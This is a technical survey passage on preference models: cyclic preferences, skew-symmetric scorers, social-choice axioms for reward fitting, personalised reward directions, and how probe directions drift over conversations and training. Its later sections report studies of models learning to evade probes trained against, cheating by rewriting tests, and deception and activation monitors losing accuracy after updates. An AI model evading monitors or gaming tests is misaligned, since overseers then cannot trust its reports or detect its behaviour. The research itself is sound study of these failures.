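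In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether such inconsistencies could be noise around a single ranking. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, using several wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. They checked for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The models violated this condition far more than the noise in a Bradley-Terry model would explain, even with the wording and order fixed. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

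Violations of strong transitivity don't have to be cycles. The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each option its own amount of noise, and that alone can produce violations. If A and B have mean utilities of 1 and 0.7 with standard deviations of 0.1, and C has a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 3, then A has the highest mean and beats B 98% of the time, but it beats C only 63% of the time.

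Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistencies by proposing that the model has several consistent rankings and follows one of them each time it chooses. This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They interpret this as a sign of plural preferences, but confusion can produce the same pattern. For example, describing how OLMo 3 7B ranked American cities by population took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, although only one order is correct. Pooling the choices of people with different rankings can also create cycles.

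A cycle among some options doesn't always prevent a best choice. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, did not fit a strict ranking of the selected models. GPT-4 still won more than half of its comparisons with each of the others.

### Scoring pairs instead of outputs

To represent cyclic preferences, a scorer must let an output's value depend on the output it is compared with. A model can do this by reading both outputs together, but this is slow when there are many outputs, and the result can depend on their order. The General Preference Model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by turning each output into a short vector once, then computing the preference between any two outputs from their vectors.

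In two dimensions, with vectors (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the score for A over B is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of the outputs can't affect which one is preferred. An output compared with itself scores zero. For vectors of length 1, the formula equals the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise.

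If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angle from each output to the next is 120°, including from C back to A. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so each output beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. This is the cycle that no single score could represent. Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1 in training, which raises each probability in this arrangement to nearly 100%.

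Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), where r is the output's reward, so s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B). With longer vectors, the score is a sum of such terms, one for each pair of coordinates, and with enough coordinates the model can represent any table of pairwise scores.

With only two coordinates it can't represent an output that beats every member of a cycle, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove. To beat A, B and C, a fourth output D would need all three to lie within the half-circle anticlockwise of it, but vectors 120° apart don't fit in a half-circle. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward:

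s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

If D has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, D wins every comparison by at least 1, because the dot product of two unit vectors can't fall below −1.

### Results on real comparisons

Zhang and colleagues first tested their model on cyclic preferences that they built from AI ratings of outputs. A cycle might rank A above B for honesty and B above C for helpfulness, then switch criteria again to rank C above A. On four such datasets, their model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50 to 63% right. This confirms that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them, since a person who applied one standard throughout might have produced none.

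Zhang and colleagues reported that the General Preference Model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain with Gemma seems to come from a weak baseline. When Huang and colleagues retrained all the models from scratch, Bradley-Terry reached 79.8% with Gemma, while the General Preference Model scored about the same as Zhang and colleagues had found with vectors of the same length. The table gives the retrained models' average accuracy, including on the newer RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four outputs.

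| Scorer | RewardBench, Gemma | RewardBench, Llama | RewardBench 2, Gemma | RewardBench 2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.8% | 90.5% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 2 coordinates | 81.0% | 91.1% | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 4 coordinates | 80.8% | 91.1% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Reward plus 2 coordinates | 82.2% | 91.8% | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The combined model does best, by about one to two points over Bradley-Terry, but this small gain isn't evidence of cycles. RewardBench consists of separate pairs with a designated winner, so a single score could in principle get all of them right. The extra coordinates may simply make the network easier to train. The "cyclic" part of the combined model also doesn't measure only cycles. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so that part could also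 favour some outputs over nearly all rivals.

The General Preference Model also rescales the coordinates by factors computed from the prompt, so that a quality can matter more for some requests than for others. In 16 comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, this rescaling raised accuracy 11 times, by 0.3 to 1.3 points, and lowered it 5 times.

The best evidence that skew-symmetric models can improve prediction comes from games. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) predicted matches between professional players of the video game StarCraft II, in which a strategy can beat one opponent and lose to another. Their model predicted 76.6% of matches correctly, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. On professional tennis, where a consistent ranking fits well, it did slightly worse, at 65.2% compared with 65.8%. So far, choices between chatbot replies seem more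 like tennis, since giving a model both replies together brought no clear gain on HH-RLHF.

### Reasons to keep the score linear

With 2,048 coordinates, a linear probe has 2,048 weights. Adding the square of every coordinate and the product of every pair would multiply that number by about a thousand. Zhu and colleagues proved a bound in which the error depends on the ratio of coordinates to comparisons, so the larger model would need about a thousand times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. A penalty on the weights or a small network reduces the number of comparisons needed, but with a few hundred labelled pairs a flexible scorer can easily do worse than a linear one.

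Linearity also makes a probe's success easier to interpret. A powerful network used as a probe might solve the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations, but a linear probe has little ability to do so. Researchers can also compare its weight vector with other directions and check whether it overlaps with length or topic, although correlated coordinates make the individual weights unreliable.

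A fixed direction is also convenient for steering, because moving a representation along w raises every output's score by the same amount. A nonlinear score has no such direction. For example, if the scorer itself multiplied harm by compliance, increasing compliance would raise the score for a benign request and lower it for a harmful one.

These advantages justify starting with a linear score, but not assuming that it is adequate. Lee and colleagues warn that studies which never try nonlinear methods can't rule out that those methods would work better. One test that takes little compute is to fit a small nonlinear network to the same frozen representations and compare it with the linear probe on held-out pairs, separately for each kind of request. If the network does much better only on harmful requests, the probe is probably missing an interaction, and adding one or two coordinates may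 be enough to capture it. Detecting cycles requires different data, in which the same people compare every pair among three outputs more than once.

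## One direction for many people or principles

Most of the probes described so far had a single weight vector, even when thousands of people supplied the choices. Suppose each person has perfectly linear preferences but a different direction, so that one favours short answers and another favours detail. Ordinary training pools their choices and returns one direction for all of them.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call this problem linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. In the linear version, each voter has a direction v and prefers output A to output B whenever v · (h_A − h_B) is positive. A training method takes the voters' comparisons and returns one direction w.

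A voter can be a principle instead of a person, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). The voter for helpfulness prefers the more helpful of two outputs, and the voter for harmlessness prefers the less harmful one.

Ge and colleagues check training methods against two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
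- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices between pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores produce that ranking. The requirement doesn't apply when the majority's choices run in a circle.

Anyone who knew the voters' directions could satisfy Pareto optimality by averaging them with positive weights, because if v · (h_A − h_B) is positive for every voter, it is also positive for the average. But the training data contain only choices, and Ge and colleagues proved that fitting one w to those choices can give B the higher score even though every voter prefers A. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses, all of which can also violate majority consistency. The restriction to linear scores matters, because Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality when each output can have any score, according to an earlier proof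 that Ge and colleagues cite.

### A large comparison can outweigh a small one

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an example that has only one voter. Let the voter's direction be (0.2, 1), and let there be three outputs:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0), C = (−0.01, 0.01)

The voter's scores are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.008 for C, so the voter prefers A to C and C to B. The w of length 1 that best fits the three choices under the Bradley-Terry loss is about (1, 0.004). It gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.01, so it ranks B above C, even though the only voter prefers C to B.

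| Choice | Loss with the voter's own direction, (0.196, 0.981) | Loss with the best fit, (1, 0.004) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| C over B | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Total | 1.89 | 1.32 |

B and C are so close together that no w of length 1 can separate their scores by more than about 0.014. The loss on the choice between them therefore stays between 0.69 and 0.70. The loss on each choice involving A can vary by a whole point, so those two choices determine the direction of w. Any w that ranks C above B must have a larger second weight than first weight, which makes the total loss at least 1.49.

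Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget. A comparison has more influence over how the fit uses this budget if its two outputs are far apart or if many other comparisons point the same way.

The problem disappears without the limit. Multiplying the voter's own direction by 1,000 puts C ahead of B by 8 points and A ahead of both by more than 190, which reduces the total loss to about 0.0003. Any w that ranks B above C has a loss of at least 0.69 on the choice between those two alone.

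Researchers usually limit the size of a probe's weights by adding a penalty on large ones. At one strength, this penalty gives exactly the solution in the table. A probe fitted to a single, perfectly consistent judge can therefore reverse some of that judge's preferences, most likely between outputs whose representations are close together.

### Disagreement imposes the same limit

When voters disagree, nobody has to add a penalty. Suppose two thirds of voters prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A. If A leads by z points, the average loss on this pair is

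(2/3) log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1/3) log(1 + e^z)

The loss is lowest, at 0.64, when z is log 2, or about 0.69. Raising z to 10 increases the loss to 3.33, because the model is then nearly certain of a choice that a third of voters reject. Disagreement thus limits how far w can grow along any disputed direction. If those directions span the whole space, the total length of w is also limited.

Ge and colleagues used this effect to construct a case with two groups of voters. Let two thirds of the voters have the direction (1, 1) and one third the direction (−1, 0), and start with three outputs:

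| Output | Score for the larger group | Score for the smaller group | Score with the fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups disagree about every pair, and the best fit is w = (0.47, 0). Ge and colleagues then add an output at (−t, 2t), where t is tiny and positive. Both groups give it a score of t, so everyone prefers it to the output at (0, 0). But its score under w is −0.47t, so it ranks lower. They also add near-copies of the other two outputs, so that every original comparison appears equally often and w barely changes.

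The case violates majority consistency too. The larger group's ranking is the majority's ranking of every pair, and w doesn't reproduce it.

Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the voters are a few principles than when they are many people, since many raters seldom agree unanimously about a pair of outputs. With three principles, unanimity is much more plausible, and it is hard to defend a score that ranks an output above one that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

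### Larger models and more even comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that replacing the linear score with a more flexible one doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality either. For polynomials of any fixed degree k, they construct a case with k(k + 1) + 2 outputs (8 for degree 2, 112 for degree 10). Two of the outputs are almost identical, and every voter prefers the same one. The other outputs constrain the polynomial so tightly that it can't bend between those two, and it ranks them in the wrong order.

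A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded weights. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers. In each construction, they fix the model's size and then choose the outputs. The theorems therefore show that size alone doesn't prevent failure, but they don't imply that a large network will fail on any particular dataset.

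Changing the comparisons works better. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear scores and assume that the differences between compared outputs all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. In that idealised setting, the best w is Pareto optimal whenever at least two voters have different directions.

The proof uses the fact that, when comparisons are this even and the length of w is fixed, a voter's loss falls as the inner product of w with that voter's direction grows. Suppose w ranked A below B although every voter prefers A. Reflecting w across the plane perpendicular to h_A − h_B would keep its length and increase its inner product with every voter's direction. This would lower the loss for every voter, so the original w couldn't have been the best fit.

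Both conditions matter, because Bradley-Terry training can still fail if the directions are even but the lengths vary with direction. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before fitting. In the one-voter example, this moves the best w of length 1 to about (0.68, 0.73), which narrowly ranks C above B. Covering the directions evenly is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest examining the principal directions of the differences to find gaps, then reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones.

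Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, but whether it should hold is debatable. If 51% of voters have one direction and 49% another, majority consistency over all possible comparisons requires w to match the first direction exactly. If two voters in a hundred switch from the first direction to the second, w must switch too. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a direction in between may be preferable in many applications.

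### Fitting the requirements directly

Another approach keeps the comparisons unchanged and replaces the loss. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills a ranking from the top down. It goes through the outputs in order of how many others they beat by majority vote, and gives each position to the first output that some linear score could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This satisfies both requirements, but it needs a linear score that respects every unanimous preference. Such a score exists if each voter's preferences follow a linear score, which may not be true of real annotators.

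Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. Because a linear score can't always produce the ranking that voters want, they allow each output a personal correction:

score = w · h + correction

Their method searches for a w and a set of corrections that together satisfy Pareto optimality and majority consistency. If the majority's choices form a cycle, it first drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one. It keeps the corrections small and penalises w for every pair that w would get wrong without them. The researchers then discard the corrections and use only w, because nobody could know the correction for a new output.

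They tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions at a time and represented each statement by 768 numbers from a text-embedding model. The table gives the share of preferences that each w reversed.

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Majority but not unanimous |
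|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The first row gives a rough idea of how often the Pareto failure occurs outside constructed examples. Reversals of unanimous preferences were rare, but they occurred in groups of only five people.

The percentages in the second row were measured on the same rankings used to fit the method, so they are less impressive than they look. Each question has four statements, which gives three independent score differences, or 1,500 across 500 questions. A direction with 768 weights has plenty of freedom to match them. The method also penalises reversals directly, whereas Bradley-Terry training fits probabilities. A test on new questions would show how much of the advantage carries over.

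A developer with a few known principles can take the simpler approach of scoring each principle separately and averaging the scores, as Multi-Head ProbeRM does with its five criteria. If output A scores higher than output B on every principle, A also has the higher average. This ranking is only as reliable as the separate scores, and the developer has to choose how to weight them.

### One direction per person

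All these repairs still produce only one direction. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints the same 49% every time. Choosing at random in proportion to popularity disappoints everyone about half the time, while giving each person the answer they prefer disappoints nobody.

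Fitting a separate probe for each person would take too many comparisons, since a representation can have thousands of coordinates. Three groups of researchers arrived at nearly the same solution in 2025. They learn a small number K of shared features from many people's choices and then describe each person by K weights:

s_u(x,y) = c_u · φ(x,y)

Here φ(x,y) lists the K shared features of an output, and c_u holds person u's weights on them. Once the features are fixed, fitting c_u to a new person's choices is ordinary logistic regression. If the features are projections of a frozen representation onto K directions, each person has a preference direction in that representation, and all these directions lie in the same K-dimensional subspace. With K = 8, each new person adds 8 weights to fit, whereas a separate probe on a 4,096-dimensional representation would add 4,096.

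*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this linear version to the frozen representation of a pretrained reward model and requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Barreto and colleagues, in their reward-feature models, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also train the network that produces the features.

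Barreto and colleagues tested their models on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same 10 comparisons in their prompts.

The shared features had to come from training that distinguished between people. When Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new user, accuracy was no higher than without adaptation. Training on pooled choices does little to make a reward model represent a property that half the raters like and half dislike, because the property doesn't help predict those choices.

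They also proved a bound on the gap between the loss on the training comparisons and the true loss across the population. Part of this bound shrinks to zero only as the number of raters grows, no matter how many comparisons each rater makes, so for a given budget it is best to ask as many different people as possible.

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers. Their method picks the pair of responses for which the person's preference is most uncertain given those answers. With 15 questions chosen this way, it performed as well as with more than 40 chosen at random.

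In a further test, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, from which the method learned their weights, and then 15 more between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised version of it. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57 to 77%). That is notable for so few questions, particularly since the shared features came from simulated users. But the study didn't include responses personalised for a different volunteer, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would have liked.

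### Where people differ

LoRe produced the largest published gains on real preference data. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries, Bose and colleagues reported that it reached 71% accuracy for new people with about four comparisons from each, compared with 61% for a single direction.

These figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*) could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and LoRe's developers told them that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the numbers.

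Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether personal directions help at all. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation:

c_u = c_shared + deviation_u

Setting all the deviations to zero leaves one direction for the whole population, so the drop in accuracy measures how much personalisation contributes. The weights can also be negative, unlike LoRe's, so with a single shared feature, one person can reward what another penalises.

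The Community Alignment test covered 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The pretrained reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and the new method predicted 67%. Removing the personal deviations changed the new method's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the improvement came from a better shared direction. LoRe, refitted to the same data, got 99.5% of its training pairs right but only 61% of new ones, which suggests that its personal weights and shared directions had mostly memorised the training pairs.

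With five comparisons from each of 60 new people, the personal direction was also less accurate than the shared one, by 1.2 points, and it was never more accurate with up to 50 comparisons. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own direction predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen other person's direction.

The method can find personal directions when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with conflicting tastes and found that a single direction was right 52% of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91% of the time. When they added an artificial preference signal to the PRISM representations, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found strong linear differences between people in the real data, but it could have missed weaker ones.

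The null result has several possible explanations. People may mostly disagree about particular topics, without consistently preferring one kind of answer. Some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness. The representation may also have lost the properties on which people actually differ, since it came from a reward model built to give everyone the same score. Barreto and colleagues found that adapting the last layer of such a model didn't help. The success with simulated users shows only that the representation kept some properties on which people could differ.

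There is also a theoretical reason to expect uneven results. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies how quickly a system of this kind stops making serious mistakes about what each person prefers. Kang proves that it learns as fast as possible if and only if the users are diverse enough that their weights, taken together, cover every shared feature that could change which response is best. If every user gives humour zero weight, for example, no number of comparisons will reveal how the outputs differ in humour. Kang also describes the experimental evidence for personalisation as mixed, citing research in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones.

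### Someone still has to choose

Personal directions are of limited use when several people have to share one output. A public notice, for example, has one text, and a developer who trains one model on one score needs one w. Even with a thousand accurate directions, someone has to choose how much each should count.

One reply is that many outputs are private. If a person asks for help with a letter, the system can use a direction fitted to that person's choices, and other people's tastes in letters don't matter. This reply is weakest when private outputs affect other people. For example, a direction fitted to a fraudster's choices might well favour persuasive lies.

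Barreto and colleagues mention that developers could add features for agreed standards, such as safety and factuality, to the learned ones. A developer could then give them fixed weights that no user's comparisons can change. This protects other people, but it leaves the developer to decide which standards to include and how heavily to weight them.

Formal requirements can narrow the choice of w without settling it. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have different directions. If Pareto optimality must hold for every possible comparison, w must lie between the two, but every direction between them qualifies, including one that gives harmlessness a thousandth of the weight of helpfulness. When one side has more votes, majority consistency requires w to be that side's direction, which gives the other side no weight.

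Fitting one direction to everyone's choices doesn't avoid the problem either, because choosing a loss means deciding how much each person's choices count. Eldagla and colleagues pool all the comparisons, so a person who made 250 of them has five times the influence of a person who made 50. Bose and colleagues first average the loss within each person, which gives the two equal influence. Comparisons between very different outputs also affect w more than comparisons between similar ones, as in the one-voter example. With separate directions, developers at least have to state the weights when they combine them, so other people can see the weights and object.

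## Whether the direction keeps its meaning across contexts

Whoever chooses the weights chooses them once. The score then has to work in conversations, on topics and in later versions of the model that the training comparisons never covered. A direction can fail there in different ways, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of stability:

- The direction is recoverable if a new probe, fitted to labelled outputs from the new context, can still predict preferences.
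- The direction still separates the same cases if the old probe gives preferred and rejected outputs clearly different scores, whichever group scores higher.
- The direction keeps its orientation if the preferred outputs still get the higher scores.

Suppose that a representation has two coordinates and that the preference direction is w = (1, 0).

| Context | Preferred output | Rejected output | Their scores |
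|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 and −2 |
| Reversed | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | −2 and 2 |
| Rotated | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 and 0 |
| Shifted | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) | −1 and −5 |

In the reversed context, a new probe would work perfectly, and the old probe still separates the outputs but always scores the rejected one higher. A researcher who only confirms that new probes work in each context would miss this. In the rotated context, the direction is recoverable, but the old probe gives both outputs the same score. In the shifted context, the old probe ranks every pair correctly, but both outputs now score below zero, so a filter that blocks scores below zero blocks both.

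### A direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found directions whose meaning changes within a single conversation. They studied Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, mainly the version with 27 billion parameters. They prepared yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no", and gave the model each question once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer token to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They fitted an "ethics" direction in the same way.

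To follow a direction through a conversation, they used a margin score. Let φ(q, a) be the regression's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. Then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over the questions. Each term is a difference between two scores, as in a comparison between two outputs. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the direction has reversed.

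Their first test used a short prompt in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answers. The assistant then gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone shrank the margin on held-out science questions, and adding the wrong answers turned it negative. The ethics direction reversed too. The model's behaviour changed along with the scores, and its accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

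Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to its training data, still labelled by the truth, and refitted it. The new direction had to identify true answers whether or not the prompt inverted the model's behaviour.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, taken from an earlier paper, was about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At each turn, they scored answers to generic questions and to questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

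Even with the more robust probe, the margin for on-topic questions turned negative in both conversations, while the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | Conversation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
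| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The answer key for the consciousness questions counts a model's denial of experience as factual, which is open to dispute. The chakras conversation doesn't depend on that judgment.

Conversations that Gemma wrote itself had similar effects. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, so larger models may be more prone to reversals. Stories had much less effect. The scores barely moved after the assistant wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and a story about a language model gaining consciousness moved them only somewhat more.

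The scores could also shift back. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin rose and fell depending on which side was speaking. In the chakras conversation, the user asked the assistant to review its answers. When the assistant criticised them, the margin partly recovered but stayed below zero. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly got worse at that point, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

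Lampinen and colleagues tested steering with a separate direction, taken from the token just before the answer and fitted to predict whether the right answer was "yes". Adding it in an empty context made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakras questions, but adding it after the chakras conversation made "no" more likely. Its effect changed little over the consciousness conversation. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction influences answers, because that direction comes from a different token.

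The study covers few conversations, and most of its examples involve role-play or unusual claims. It shows that a direction can reverse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Did the beliefs change, or did the probe measure something else?

The model may have come to treat the claims in the conversation as true. Or the probe may always have measured something other than factuality that agreed with it in the training data, such as what the assistant's current character would sincerely say.

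Training on opposite-day examples doesn't rule out the second reading. A person playing opposite day says false things without meaning them, while the character in the chakras conversation means what it says. A probe for sincere claims would therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakras conversation.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can completely confuse two such properties. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a probe fitted only on ally trials can't distinguish them.

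Jayabahu measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, a probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still recoverable, but the first probe had in effect learned the prescribed answer.

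The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may have found a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. In a harder version, the model had to compute the bit by comparing two quantities, and a mixed probe on Gemma still reached 1.000, though only in later layers. A reversed score is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer represents the truth.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a related confusion in ordinary question answering. Tran fitted a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer was correct, then applied the same probe after the user replied. When the user only asked again and the model kept its wrong answer, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user supplied. The score seemed to track whichever answer the model was settling on. Results on Llama-3-8B partly supported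 this, but the pattern did not appear again on new questions for four other models.

A model's behaviour can help decide between the readings. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and tested claims those figures would have believed, such as Darwin's belief in a luminiferous aether that transmits light. They wrote such a claim into the model's side of the conversation, then asked "Are you sure?" to see whether the model defended it. They also checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering a further question.

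The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B. The change in truth score uses a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

| Training | Change in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

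In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. That row uses a different set of false claims, and its score change comes from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

Prompting a model to play a character also changed what it said without moving the truth score much. This contrasts with the reversals in Gemma, but the studies used different models and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues also scored short standalone statements instead of answers within a developing conversation.

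Running the same behavioural tests at the end of the chakras conversation would help distinguish role-play from a change in something like belief. If Gemma abandoned its claims when challenged and did not use them to solve other problems, that would support the role-play reading. Lampinen and colleagues favour that reading, partly because the scores change so readily with the speaker.

### How far this carries over to preferences

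Researchers fitted all of these probes to labels for truth or ethics, not preference, mostly on one-word answers or short statements. The probes' reversals don't establish that a score for helpfulness would reverse too.

However, the methods have the same weakness, because preference probes also learn from contexts in which several properties coincide. Gilg and colleagues found that a direction fitted to Gemma's own choices changed sign under an evil persona.

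A probe fitted to human choices might lose only part of its meaning. In the earlier example with usefulness, error and length, the sound output A = (1, 0, 2) scores 3 and the flawed output B = (1, 1, 0) scores 1. Suppose a conversation reverses only how the model represents errors on its topic. A then becomes (1, 1, 2), B becomes (1, 0, 0), and both score 2. If the weight on error were −2 instead of −1, the flawed output would score higher. This kind of reversal affects a score more when the score puts more weight on factual errors.

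### Changes from further training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents that training a model on a probe's score can teach it to evade the probe. The model's representations can also drift when the probe isn't used in training.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes little drift in a direction. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with three to four billion parameters to write code. In one condition, the models could cheat by rewriting the tests. Wu and Tang extracted directions for shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated by averaging the differences within pairs of sentences about other subjects. The directions before and after training had cosine similarities of at least 0.99, with or without cheating.

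A cosine near 1 shows that the new direction is almost parallel to the old one on those sentences, but not where the model's new outputs score. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the calculation. Still, Tsatsos found that some models trained only with reinforcement learning had barely changed, with cosines of at least 0.9998 between old and new activations for the same prompt.

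Reinforcement learning can make probes less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used probes to recover which task belonged to which item in a list. While an Olmo 3 model was trained on code, a fixed probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Probes refitted at each stage ended at 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Jayabahu also cites a study in which deception probes had an average AUC of 0.376 outside their training domain after reinforcement learning that never used the probes.

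*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of ordinary updates. Duan fitted probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. The updates were either quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or fine-tuning with small added matrices. A large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

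| Update | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 43–54% | 13.75% |

The 2,520 results behind these rates overlap heavily because they include several layers and repeated fits to much of the same data. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is still large. Quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, but fine-tuning can reorganise it.

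The loss also depended on what the probe measured. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for private information but only 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that narrow details may lie along directions where activations vary little, which makes them easier to displace. This might also explain why probes for broad concepts such as deception moved less during reinforcement learning than probes for items in a list.

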